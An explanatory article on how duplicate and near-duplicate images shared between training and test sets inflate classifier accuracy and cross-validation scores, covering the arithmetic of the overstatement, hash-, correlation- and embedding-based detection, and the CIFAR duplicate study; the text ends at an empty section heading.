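# Near-duplicate images across training and test sets, and how they inflate cross-validation scores

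## What a held-out test measures, and how copies distort it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat or truck, healthy or infected cell, or one of several strains of malicious software. Its rules come from a training set of pictures whose classes programmers already know. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers agree with those labels. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which often have millions of these adjustable numbers, called weights.

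To measure how good the classifier is, its makers test it on a test set, a batch of labelled pictures held out of training. The share it labels correctly is its accuracy, which people use to compare classifiers. But large collections of pictures often contain copies. If one copy goes into the training set and another into the test set, the classifier can label the second correctly because it trained on the first, and its accuracy comes out higher than it would on new pictures. This is a form of leakage, which is when information about test images reaches the classifier during training.

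### Held-out images and k-fold cross-validation

A model's accuracy on its training set is a poor measure of how well it will predict new examples. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the extreme case of a model that merely repeats the labels of its training examples. Such a model gets a perfect score on those examples but predicts nothing useful about any others.

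Holding images out fixes this if the test images are drawn at random from the population on which people will use the classifier and have no other connection with the training images. The share of test images that the finished classifier labels correctly is then an unbiased estimate of p, the probability that it correctly labels an image from that population. Unbiased means that the estimate's errors average to zero over many test sets. With n independent test images, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.3 percentage points for a classifier that is right 80% of the time and a test set of 1,000.

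A single split into training and test sets leaves part of the data unused for training, and the result depends on which images land in which set. The usual solution is k-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the images and divides them into k equal parts, called folds. For each fold, the procedure trains a classifier from scratch on the other k − 1 folds and measures its accuracy on the fold left out. The cross-validation score is the average of the k accuracies. With 1,000 images and k = 5, the procedure trains five classifiers, each on 800 images, and tests each on the remaining 200, so every image is tested exactly once. Common choices of k are 5 and 10. In leave-one-out cross-validation, k equals the number of images, so each fold holds a single image.

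Shuffling and dividing the images this way produces an image-level split, which treats each image as a separate item. The split is sound only if the images are "independent and identically distributed", meaning that they all come from the same process and that no image carries information about which others the process has produced. According to the scikit-learn documentation, this assumption is common in theory but rarely holds in practice.

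### How test images come to be related to training images

The simplest problem is a dataset that contains the same picture twice. This can happen when a program that collects photographs from the web finds the same one on two sites and keeps both copies. If the decoded pixels are identical, the copies are exact duplicates. More often, somebody has resized one copy, recompressed it or shifted its colours, which makes the two near-duplicates. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, call these two cases hard and soft leakage, respectively. A test image is leaked if the training set contains an exact or near-duplicate of it, and clean otherwise.

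Two different photographs can also look almost the same, such as two frames from one burst or two shots of the same loudspeaker taken a step apart. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of classifiers' mistakes on a large photograph collection, counts pictures from one scene or photo shoot as near-duplicates, along with crops and resizes. It leaves open how similar a training image can be to a test image before it does harm, and there is no natural cutoff. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) puts doubtful cases in a separate category, "very similar", for pairs whose difference shows only at a second glance.

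Resizing pushes more pairs into that region. Most networks take input of one fixed size, so users shrink every picture to fit. When a photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels is shrunk to 224 by 224, a common input size, each remaining pixel stands for about 120 of the originals. At 32 by 32, each stands for nearly 6,000. The classifier trains on the shrunken pictures, which may have lost whatever distinguished them at full size.

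Images may also share an origin without looking like copies. Two cells on one microscope slide share the stain, the lamp and the camera. Two scans of one patient show the same anatomy and usually come from the same machine. Malicious programs come in families, each descended from one code base, and when researchers convert program files into images, the shared code appears as shared texture. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, even found different files that produce identical images.

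Whether a shared origin between training and test images undermines a test depends on what the score is meant to show. A hospital can fairly test on new scans of old patients if it wants to follow those patients, but not if it wants to diagnose new ones. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) likewise count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns data with that same dependence. Malware is an awkward case because the class to be predicted is usually the family. Every test image must then have relatives in training, or the classifier could not learn to name its family, so the problem arises only when relatives are so alike that they amount to copies. When shared origin does undermine the claim, the remedy is to treat related images as one group and keep each group entirely in either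 the training set or the test set, which makes the split group-disjoint.

### Why a copy is easy to get right

The nearest-neighbour rule shows the mechanism in its simplest form. It stores every training image with its label and gives a new image the label of the stored image that differs from it least. If the store contains an exact duplicate of the new image, the difference is zero and the rule returns the duplicate's label, regardless of what the picture shows.

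Suppose someone labels each distinct picture in a collection by tossing a coin and gives copies the same label, so there is no pattern to learn. A classifier that memorizes its training images will be right about half the time on test images with no copy in the training set, and every time on those with an exact duplicate there. If 30% of the test images have such a duplicate, the expected score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65%. A reader who didn't know the labels were random would conclude that the classifier had learned to predict them from the images.

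Training a neural network has much the same effect as storing the training images, though the network keeps no copies of them. The algorithm goes through the training set many times, changing the weights in small steps that each lower the error on a few images. Every network that Barz and Denzler tested had enough capacity to memorise its whole training set, meaning it could label every training image correctly even without learning a general rule. A small change in the input usually changes the output only a little, so the fit extends to images that differ by a few pixels. Data augmentation, the routine practice of training on shifted, stretched or recoloured versions of each image, extends it further, because many near-duplicates differ from their originals in the same ways. A near-duplicate in the test set has therefore, in effect, been in the training set too.

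Classifiers that can fit single examples more freely gain more from copies. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) put copies of test rows into the training data for up to 2,047 datasets and compared the scores with those from the same procedure without copies. Roth measured the effect as the average rise in score divided by its standard deviation across datasets. At 10% duplication, the effect was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a rigid method that treats each column of the data separately, 0.44 for logistic regression, 1.01 for nearest neighbours, and 1.11 for decision trees allowed to branch until every training example has its own branch. The datasets were tables of numbers, and Roth leaves open whether the results extend to images, so the order of the classifiers is a better guide than the sizes of the effects. The order matters when comparing classifiers, because a test with copies in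 it favours the one that memorises best.

Samples that share an origin can also inflate a test score, even when none are copies. Researchers who work with radio recordings of drones routinely cut them into short segments, then split the segments at random between training and test sets. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) studied this practice with an artificial version of the data in which the truth was known. Each segment consisted of 20 numbers. One carried a weak signal of the class, enough for an accuracy of about 65% at best. The other 19 carried an offset specific to the recording, which was the same for all 50 of its segments and unrelated to the class. Random noise was added to all 20 numbers. There were eight recordings per class, and the classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

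With no offsets, a random split of the segments gave 62.8% accuracy and a split that kept recordings whole gave 61.7%. With offsets twice as large as the noise, the random split gave 99.5% and the grouped split gave 51.5%, about what guessing would give. The forest had learned to identify the recording, which was enough to predict the label because each recording has only one. The 48-point gap is larger than the 35 points between 65% and a perfect score because the offsets also obscured the weak true signal, lowering accuracy on new recordings while the reported accuracy rose.

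The classes are easier to separate by their recordings' offsets when there are few recordings. By Thomas Cover's theorem, a flat boundary can always separate N points in general position, however they are labelled, if there are at least N dimensions. When N is twice the number of dimensions, the chance is still one half. With 19 offset dimensions, a flat boundary can therefore always separate up to nine recordings per class. At 32 per class, it would almost never separate them, but the forest, which is not confined to flat boundaries, still scored 97.2% on the random split. Real recordings showed a similar effect. Holding whole recordings out of training lowered Shulman's score for telling two drone models apart from 0.74 to 0.46, about the level of chance.

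### The size of the overstatement

Let s be the share of test images that are leaked, L the accuracy on those, and C the accuracy on the clean ones. The overall score is the weighted average

score = s × L + (1 − s) × C.

If C is what the classifier would achieve on new images, the overstatement is the difference between the score and C:

score − C = s × (L − C).

If 30% of test images have near-duplicates in the training set, and a model scores 98% on those images and 80% on the rest, its overall score is 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 80 = 85.4%. That is 5.4 points too high as an estimate of its accuracy on new images.

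Because the overstatement is a product, even a large share of copies doesn't inflate the score if the classifier is just as accurate on clean images. L cannot exceed 100%, so the overstatement cannot exceed s × (100% − C). If a classifier is right on 99% of clean images, 30% leakage adds at most 0.3 points, but if it is right on only half of them, the same leakage could add 15. Scores can therefore be inflated most on hard tasks, which Shulman's theory also predicts for recordings.

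If s and L are known, the accuracy on clean images is C = (score − s × L)/(1 − s). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) does this calculation for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. If only s is known, setting L to 100% gives the lowest possible value of C, which is 79.1% in the example.

The weak point is the assumption that C represents accuracy on new images in general. The leaked images may be easier to classify, for instance because they come from a class with very little variety, and then the classifier would have done well on them even without the copies. If L₀ is the accuracy it would have had on the leaked images without their copies in training, the copies added s × (L − L₀) to the score. If L₀ is 92% in the example, they added 1.8 points rather than 5.4, though the gap between leaked and clean images is still 18 points. Larson and Leach allow for part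 of this by reweighting the clean images to the same mix of malware families as the leaked ones before comparing them. Retraining without the copies tests L₀ more directly, but it also changes the training set.

Copies can also lower a score. When the copy in the training set has a different label from the test image, a model that reproduces the memorized label gets the test image wrong. Ramos and colleagues observed some scores that fell for this reason.

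### Why more folds and more repeats do not help

It is tempting to think that cross-validation evens the problem out, since every image takes its turn on both sides. The arithmetic goes the other way. Suppose a collection holds m copies of one picture, and the shuffle puts each copy into one of k folds at random. Consider one copy when its fold is the test fold. The training set lacks a copy only if all the other m − 1 are in that same fold. Each of them is there with probability 1/k, and all of them together with probability (1/k)^(m−1). The test image therefore has a copy in training with probability

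1 − (1/k)^(m−1).

| Copies of the picture (m) | 5 folds | 10 folds | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.99% | 100% |

Making the folds equal in size changes these figures very slightly. In a collection of n images split into k equal folds, a test image's partner can be in any of the n − 1 other places, and n − n/k of those are outside the test fold. For 1,000 images and five folds, that is 800 out of 999, or 80.1%. For leave-one-out, it is 999 out of 999, because the test fold contains only one image.

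More folds thus mean more leakage. If 37.5% of a collection consists of pairs, and L and C stay at 98% and 80%, five folds leak 30% of the test images and give the 85.4% score of the earlier example. Ten folds leak 33.75% and give 86.1%, while leave-one-out leaks 37.5% and gives 86.75%. A single random split into 80% training and 20% test images leaks the same share as five folds, because the partner of a test image again has an 80% chance of landing in the training set.

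Averaging over folds cannot remove the error, because it raises the score in every fold. The mean is again a weighted average of L and C, with the mean leaked share as the weight. Reshuffling the images changes which pairs are split between the training and test sets, but hardly changes how many. Suppose the collection has 10,000 images, with 2,000 in each of five test folds. The fold scores would then vary by chance around 85.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A paper might report 85.4 ± 0.8, even though the accuracy on clean images would be 80%, nearly seven standard deviations lower.

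*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) points out that repeating cross-validation on one fixed dataset measures the variation that comes from splitting, and leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having drawn this dataset and not another. A small spread between repeats therefore deserves less confidence than it inspires. Leave-one-out has no split noise, since there is only one way to put each image in its own fold, but it leaks every near-duplicate pair, because each test image's copy is always in the training set. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) write in *Model validation in machine learning* that repetition narrows the scatter around an estimate of the wrong quantity.

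The spread of scores across folds is a poor gauge of uncertainty, even without deliberately planted copies. Roth computed the usual 95% confidence interval from five folds on each of more than 1,700 datasets. On average, the interval contained the accuracy measured on a large separate test set only 55% of the time, mainly because the calculation treats the folds as independent when they share most of their training data.

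A dataset with related images also has fewer independent records than its size suggests. Baygin and colleagues approximate the effective number of independent records as N/(1 + (m̄ − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of records, m̄ is the average cluster size, and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. In their example, 30 people each contribute 20 segments of brain recordings, with ρ = 0.6. For a claim about new people, the 600 segments are equivalent to about 48 independent records. A collection made up entirely of exact pairs has ρ = 1 and m̄ = 2, so its effective size is half its count.

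### The same fault in other sciences

These problems also occur outside image research. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected 22 reviews, spanning 17 scientific fields, that had found errors in research using machine learning. Every review found leakage, and the errors affected 294 papers in total. They regard this number as a lower bound, because most of the reviewers had read the papers without checking code or data. They classify leakage into eight types. They count duplicates as a failure to separate training from test data, and samples from the same patient as a case where the test set does not represent the population of interest.

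By May 2024, the running list that accompanies the work, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 41 papers from 30 fields, reporting errors that affect 648 others. Four of its entries, in autism diagnosis, toxicology, radiology and dermatology, name duplicates among the faults, and eleven name dependence between training and test samples. These counts show that the fault is common, but not how many points it added in each case. That depends on s, L and C, and nobody can know s for a collection of images without first finding the copies.

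## How duplicate and near-duplicate images are found

A collection of 60,000 images contains 1.8 billion pairs, too many for people to check by eye. Programs instead reduce each image to a fingerprint that is quick to compare, then report the pairs whose fingerprints are equal or close. The strictest methods miss altered copies. More tolerant methods catch many of those, but also report different pictures that look alike.

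### File hashes and pixel hashes

The strictest method is to compare file hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a fixed-length number, in this case 256 bits, from the bytes of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. A program can therefore find identical files by hashing each file once and sorting the hashes, without comparing every pair of files.

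Changing a single byte of a file produces an unrelated hash. Renaming the file doesn't affect the hash, because the name is not part of the contents, but saving a photograph in another format or changing the date in its metadata does, even if the image looks exactly the same. Matching hashes are therefore conclusive evidence of a duplicate, but images whose hashes differ may still be duplicates. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, compared the files in a widely used collection of brain scans and found no exact match between training and test images. A more tolerant method found near-duplicates in the training set for 460 of the 1,600 test images.

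The pixel hash applies the same function to the decoded image, so it depends only on the grid of pixel values. It stays the same when the metadata changes or the image is converted between lossless formats. Larson and Leach describe two Android apps that differ only in a signing certificate and a version string. The files have different hashes, but their code is identical, so both apps produce the same image and the same pixel hash. Malware researchers usually remove duplicates by file hash, which leaves such pairs in place.

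A pixel hash fails to match two copies of an image if even one pixel differs. Saving an image as a JPEG slightly changes many pixels because the compression discards fine detail, and resizing replaces the whole pixel grid.

### Perceptual hashes

Finding near-duplicates requires a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the image changes slightly. A perceptual hash, usually 64 bits long, has this property. One of the simplest is dHash (difference hash), which the article *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python* credits to Neal Krawetz's work on photo forensics. The version in DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, converts the image to grey and shrinks it to nine pixels wide and eight high. It then records, as a 1 or a 0, whether each pixel is brighter than the one before it in the same row. Each row gives eight comparisons, so the eight rows give 64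 bits.

To compare two of these hashes, a program counts the bits in which they differ, which is their Hamming distance. Here is the procedure on an image of four pixels by three, which gives nine bits:

| Image | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 90, 95 | 60, 120, 130, 40 | 30, 50, 20, 70 | 001 110 101 |
| Brightened copy | 220, 200, 112, 110 | 81, 139, 151, 60 | 49, 71, 40, 91 | 000 110 101 |
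| Mirror image | 95, 90, 180, 200 | 40, 130, 120, 60 | 70, 20, 50, 30 | 011 100 010 |

Every pixel in the copy is 15 to 22 levels brighter, as if someone had lightened the picture and compressed it again. The Hamming distance from the original is 1. The bit that changed compares the last two pixels of the top row, which were almost equal, so a small compression error reversed their order. The mirror image differs from the original in five of the nine bits, about as many as an unrelated picture would.

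Another perceptual hash, pHash, works with waves of brightness instead of neighbouring pixels. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023), in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, describe a version that starts from a shrunken image x, here a grey grid of 32 by 32 pixels. The program applies the discrete cosine transform, which, apart from constant factors, is

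F(u, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i, j) cos(π(2i + 1)u/64) cos(π(2j + 1)v/64),

where i and j run over the rows and columns from 0 to 31. F(u, v) measures how strongly the brightness follows a wave with u half-cycles from top to bottom and v from left to right. The program keeps the 64 values for which u and v are between 0 and 7. These describe the broad shapes in the picture, while the rest hold the fine detail that compression and resizing disturb. Each bit is 1 if its value is above the mean of the 64, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the brightness of every pixel by the same factor multiplies the 64 values and their mean alike, so the hash stays the same.

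DataEval's tutorial *Detecting common augmentations as duplicates* tested forms of pHash and dHash that allow for flips and quarter turns on 30 altered versions of one synthetic texture. The hashes matched only nine: a quarter turn, a half turn, two flips, two blurred copies, a darker copy, a more saturated one and one with inverted colours. They missed turns of 15 and 45 degrees, a shift of hue, a brighter copy and copies with an erased patch. They also missed every crop, including one that kept 80% of the width and height, although DataEval's documentation recommends dHash for cropped or slightly shifted images. The hashes missed the greyscale version too, even though both start from grey values, so the tutorial's criterion for a match was probably very strict. Allowing hashes to differ by a few bits might have caught some of the others.

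### Flipped and rotated copies

Flipped copies need separate treatment, as the mirror image in the example shows. The usual remedy is to hash each image as it is and again after each flip or quarter turn, and to accept a match with any of these versions. A square image has eight such orientations. In work presented in 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, Adimoolam and colleagues checked three collections of aerial and satellite photographs using six of these orientations, leaving out the two reflections across a diagonal.

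Researchers use the AICrowd Mapping Challenge dataset to train neural networks to outline buildings. Copies can distort scores on this task just as they do in classification. The dataset has 280,741 training images and 60,317 validation images, and many researchers use the validation images as a test set. Adimoolam and colleagues counted images as duplicates only if their pHashes were identical (a Hamming distance of zero). Before rotating or flipping any images, they found matches in the training set for 93% of the validation images. They also found matches for 93% of the images in the separate test set.

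Counting rotated and flipped copies as duplicates had a larger effect within the training set, where it raised the share of images with a duplicate from 59% to 90%. Removing all duplicates, along with every training image that matched a validation image, left only 15,392 training images, about 5% of the original number.

HiSup, a network trained on this collection, had an average precision of 79.7 on test images with an exact duplicate in training and 65.4 on the others. Average precision is a score out of 100 for how well the predicted outlines agree with the correct ones. HiSup's score on the whole test set was also high, at 79.4, because nearly all the test images have a duplicate in training. The images without duplicates may have been harder for other reasons. But Adimoolam and colleagues also found that HiSup and another network, PolyWorld, reproduced mistakes in the collection's hand-drawn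 outlines, which is difficult to explain without memorization.

To test pHash, they built a set of 10,000 images in which 7,501 belonged to groups of one original and two copies. pHash missed two of these and produced no false matches. They also tried average hash, a simpler method that records whether each pixel of a shrunken image is brighter than the mean. It missed 218 and wrongly flagged 664 of the 2,499 images that had no copy. All the copies were exact, flipped or rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, which are the changes the procedure was designed to find. The near-perfect result therefore does not extend to crops or heavy compression.

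The few matches in the other two collections were false. They were low-contrast pictures of water or grassland in one collection and blank tiles in the other, where about 1% of images matched. Pictures with little detail have similar hashes wherever they were taken.

### Why medical scans cause false alarms

False matches would be extremely rare if each bit had an independent 50% chance of differing between unrelated images. The Hamming distance between two 64-bit hashes would average 32, with a standard deviation of 4. There are about 8.3 million ways to choose up to five of the 64 bits, so the probability of a distance of 5 or less would be 8.3 million divided by 2⁶⁴, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. Comparing 5,216 training images with 624 test images involves about 3.3 million pairs, so the chance of even one false match would be less than one in 500,000.

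Vangala and colleagues ran dHash on a popular collection of children's chest X-rays, with a maximum distance of 5 between hashes, a common default. It flagged 93% of the test images as copies of training images. When they compared the files and the pixels directly, they found no copies.

The coin-toss calculation fails because every chest X-ray shows the ribs, heart and lungs in roughly the same places, so most comparisons between neighbouring pixels come out the same way for every child. Each test image has 5,216 chances to match. If all pairs were equally likely to match, a false-match rate of about one in 2,000 would be enough to flag 93% of the test images. On the brain scans, the same settings flagged 63% of the test images, more than twice the share that the paper's preferred method found.

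Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, avoided perceptual hashing for this reason in a study of pneumonia classifiers. Their 93% is not a second confirmation of the finding, because the two teams overlap and used the same chest X-rays. Vangala and colleagues had shown that a program could distinguish the official test images from the training images better than chance, and they wanted to rule out copies as an explanation for this and related effects. If they had relied on dHash, they would have mistaken a difference between the two sets for massive leakage. The collection contains exact duplicates, 26 in the training set and six in the test set, but none crosses from one set to the other.

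### Comparing thumbnails directly

Both teams used normalised cross-correlation instead. They shrank each image to a grey thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels, which gives 4,096 values. For two thumbnails x and y with mean brightness x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

ρ(x, y) = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

Subtracting the means removes differences in overall brightness, and dividing by the square root removes differences in contrast. The result is 1 if the thumbnails are otherwise identical and −1 if one is the negative of the other. Recompressing an image changes the result only slightly. In the example above, the original has a correlation of more than 0.999 with the brightened copy but 0.40 with the mirror image. Because the formula compares pixels in the same position, it misses most flipped, rotated or heavily cropped copies, as an ordinary perceptual hash does.

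Both teams counted a pair as near-duplicates if ρ was at least 0.98. If a copy equals the original plus random noise, and the standard deviation of the noise is r times that of the image, then the correlation is about 1/√(1 + r²). This is 0.98 when r is 0.20, so the threshold allows noise up to about a fifth as strong as the image's own variation in brightness. A threshold of 0.95 would allow noise about a third as strong.

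Different chest X-rays are also highly correlated. The typical test image had a correlation of 0.90 with its best match in the training set. But the thumbnails keep enough detail to separate the scans of two children at a threshold of 0.98, which 64 bits could not do. At a threshold of 0.95, 14 of the 624 test images did have a match, and these were marked for inspection by eye.

Comparing every pair is feasible for collections of a few thousand images. Once a program has centred each thumbnail's pixel values and scaled them to length 1, the correlation between two thumbnails is their dot product, so a single matrix multiplication gives the correlations for all pairs.

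### Embeddings and nearest-neighbour search

A crop or rotation moves every pixel but leaves most of the content in place. To recognise such copies, researchers use a neural network that has already learned from a large number of images. It turns each picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and gives similar lists to pictures with similar content. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings q and c is their cosine similarity,

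cos(q, c) = q · c / (|q| |c|),

where q · c is the sum of the products of their entries and |q| is the length of q as a vector. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

Ramos and colleagues used embeddings to look for test images in training collections. For a small collection, they compared each test image with every training image. For larger ones they used Faiss, a software library that indexes the embeddings so that a search doesn't have to examine them all. Such a search can miss the closest match. On LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, a single index gave poor results, so they built a separate one for every million images.

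Researchers tested three networks on the 31,783 photographs in Flickr30k. ResNet-152 had been trained to classify photographs, DINOv2 to learn from unlabelled pictures, and CLIP to match pictures with captions. The researchers flipped, rotated, cropped, blurred, resized, recoloured or added noise to 5,000 of the photographs. For each altered photograph, they then checked whether the nearest embedding in the full collection was that of the original.

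All three networks found every unaltered photograph. DINOv2 did best with changes of colour but poorly with crops, flips and rotations. CLIP did well with crops, horizontal flips, noise and resizing. Ramos and colleagues say that crops and other geometric changes are the most common differences between copies in different datasets, so they chose CLIP. Using CLIP also saved work because LAION comes with precomputed CLIP embeddings.

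Every image has a nearest neighbour, so Ramos and colleagues set similarity thresholds for deciding which matches were copies, 0.98 for identical images and 0.95 for near-identical ones. Every unaltered photograph met both thresholds. Only 8% of the altered ones reached 0.98 and 16% reached 0.95, although the nearest-neighbour search had often found the right original. The leakage rates they report are therefore low estimates. It is hard to judge how low, because their alterations included inverted colours and 45-degree rotations, which are presumably rarer among real copies than resizing is.

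The strict thresholds kept false alarms down. At 0.95, the false-positive rate was at most 2.08 × 10⁻⁷, or 33 pairs out of 159 million comparisons between different photographs. Even this rate would be too high for LAION, where it would give each test image about 85 false matches. The actual rate there must have been much lower, because the team flagged only about a tenth of the images in the worst-affected benchmark. A false-positive rate measured on a small collection is thus a poor guide to the rate in a much larger one. Not all the matches are copies in the ordinary sense, since the near-identical pairs often show the same person or object in different poses.

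Combining methods can also find duplicates that a single method misses. DataEval's tutorial includes a detector that finds small distinctive patches at any angle and counts how often each kind occurs. It matched 15 of the 30 altered textures, including those rotated by 15 and 45 degrees, but missed plain flips, which the hashes had caught. Together the two methods caught 22. Neither caught crops, hue shifts or erased patches.

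### Choosing and checking a threshold

Every method except exact hashing needs a threshold, and one that works for holiday photographs may fail on X-rays. The easiest way to check a threshold is to vary it. In the brain scans, 460 test images had a match with a correlation of at least 0.98, and 432 had a match of at least 0.995, so the exact threshold within that range matters little. Most test images had a best match with a correlation around 0.92, but a second cluster had correlations close to 1. The chest X-rays had a similar main cluster but no second one, which suggests that the second cluster in the brain scans consists of copies.

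Larson and Leach varied the maximum pHash distance from 0 to 10 on a collection of malware images. At a distance of 0, 38% of the test images had a match in the training set, and at 4, the value they chose, 51% did. Most of the leakage they report for this collection would therefore be found at any maximum distance, but about a quarter depends on the value they chose.

A stable count can still be wrong if the detector confuses the same images at every setting. To guard against this, the detector can be run on a control collection that resembles the images under study but has no copies across the training and test sets. The chest X-rays were the control for the brain scans, and none of their test images had a match at a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the method does not flag scans merely for showing the same anatomy, though it is slightly circular, because the control was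 judged clean partly by the same correlation.

Labels offer another check, because if two matched images have different labels, either the match is false or one of the labels is questionable. In five of the seven malware collections that Larson and Leach checked, at most 0.15% of the pairs within distance 4 had different labels, compared with 50–99% of random pairs. In the other two, the rates were 18.7% and 10.5%. Larson and Leach attribute these higher rates to the labels, because the rates were already 20.1% and 7.7% among pairs with identical hashes. This fits the first collection better than the second, where false matches could explain some of the rise from 7.7% to 10.5%.

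They treat the share of mismatched labels as an upper limit on false matches, but this share doesn't count false matches between different programs of the same family, because those have the same label. To check for these without relying on the images, they used MOTIF, a collection that includes the original program files. They compared the files with TLSH, a hash that stays similar when a file's bytes change only a little. The median TLSH distance was 1 for pairs of programs whose images had identical pHashes and 4 for pairs whose pHashes differed by one to four bits. It was 280 for other pairs in the same family and 390 for pairs from different families. A pHash threshold of 4 bits therefore picked out near-copies of the same program.

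That result holds only for the kind of image they tested. Another malware collection has two images of each program, one made directly from its bytes and the other from how often each pair of neighbouring bytes occurs. Among image pairs with identical pHashes, the family labels differed in 2.3% of pairs of the first kind and 41.8% of pairs of the second. Larson and Leach therefore counted only exact duplicates when comparing the two.

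A threshold can also be set from the collection itself. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) looked for medical test images among 1.85 million figures from research papers. They took 5,000 of the figures, found each one's nearest neighbour among the rest, and set the threshold distance so that only 1% of the 5,000 had a neighbour within it. This adjusts for how alike medical images are, but it assumes that the collection contains few duplicates. If more than 1% of the figures had an exact duplicate, the threshold would be zero.

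Xu and colleagues ran two controls with two embedding networks. Neither network matched any of 2,000 paintings to the medical figures, but this was the easier control because a painting is unlikely to resemble an X-ray. In a set of radiology images from a different source, the stricter network flagged 0.9%, close to the intended 1%, while the other flagged 4.9%.

In one of the medical test sets, SLAKE-En, the networks flagged 4.2% and 19.8% of the images, 20 different images in all. Xu and colleagues inspected each one beside its match. At most one was a true duplicate, and the other 19 were scans of different patients taken from the same angle. The threshold had correctly identified unusually similar images, but similarity alone did not show that they were copies. When there are few enough candidate pairs, someone has to look at them, as Barz and Denzler did when they sorted theirs by hand.

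## CIFAR: web photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small labelled photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton compiled them in 2009, and over the next decade the two datasets became some of the most common tests for new image classifiers. In 2019 Barz and Denzler searched both test sets for images with copies in the corresponding training set. They found hundreds, but the copies inflated scores by less than the best-known figure from their paper suggests.

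### From web searches to thumbnails

The photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million pictures. Its makers typed some 75,000 nouns into image search engines and shrank every result to 32 by 32 pixels. For CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky and colleagues chose ten classes, such as frog and truck, and paid students to reject the pictures that did not fit. The finished dataset has 6,000 images per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrower classes, such as cockroach and maple tree, with 600 images each. Krizhevsky made an image-level split of CIFAR-10 by choosing 1,000 test images at random from each class.

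Before using Tiny Images as extra training data, *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed every picture that matched a CIFAR test image, about 24,000 for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for CIFAR-100. These counts probably include the test images themselves, so the web searches had returned on average one or two other copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and five of each CIFAR-100 test image.

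Krizhevsky and colleagues removed duplicates from CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values, and set the threshold loosely enough to catch re-saved JPEGs as well as identical copies. But this distance grows quickly under changes that a viewer hardly notices. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so if recompression changes each by about 4 levels out of 255, the distance is 4 × √3,072, or about 220. Brightening the picture by 20 levels makes it about 1,100. Cropping 3% off one side of the original photograph moves the contents of the thumbnail by up to a pixel, which changes the values along every edge in the picture. A threshold loose enough to catch all such copies would also match different pictures with little contrast, such as two planes against a clear sky.

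CIFAR-100 even has ten identical images in both its training and test sets, so its makers may have skipped this step. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022) found them by accident in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, when they traced the rare failures of their method for detecting whether a picture was in a network's training data. Six of the ten images have different labels in the two sets: three are labelled otter in one and seal in the other, two are labelled girl and baby, and one is labelled oak and willow. They found no identical images in CIFAR-10.

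### Sorting the pairs by hand

To find altered copies, Barz and Denzler used embeddings from a small network they had trained on the CIFAR training images. They trained it with data augmentation, so it learned to give similar embeddings to shifted or recoloured versions of the same picture. They paired each test image with its closest training image, then sorted the pairs from most to least similar.

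A single annotator went down the list. For each pair, the screen showed both images, the distance between their embeddings and a picture of the pixel-by-pixel difference. The annotator chose one of four categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Almost all pixels are approximately identical |
| Near-duplicate | Both images come from one camera shot, but somebody has processed them differently |
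| Very similar | The contents differ, but only a second glance shows it |
| Different | Everything else |

Pairs in the first category need not match pixel for pixel, and Barz and Denzler count the first three categories together as duplicates. Most of the pairs they found were near-duplicates. The annotator stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row, which saved a lot of work but could end the search too early. If one in 20 of the pairs at that point were duplicates, there would be a 36% chance that the next 20 were all different.

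In CIFAR-10, 286 test images (2.9%) had a duplicate in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 891 (8.9%) did. Barz and Denzler report 3.3% and 10% because they also count 39 and 104 duplicates within the test sets. The duplicates were concentrated in narrow classes. Cockroaches had 33 among their 100 test images, oranges 29 and lawn mowers 28, while bowls, buses and forests had none. Barz and Denzler suppose that it is easier to find thousands of different birds than hundreds of different maple trees.

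Barz and Denzler then replaced all 325 duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set and all 995 in the CIFAR-100 test set with other pictures from Tiny Images. They inspected each candidate beside its three nearest neighbours in the existing data and rejected it if it duplicated any of them. The resulting test sets are called ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. They left the training sets unchanged so that people could test their existing networks on the new images.

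### The effect on error rates

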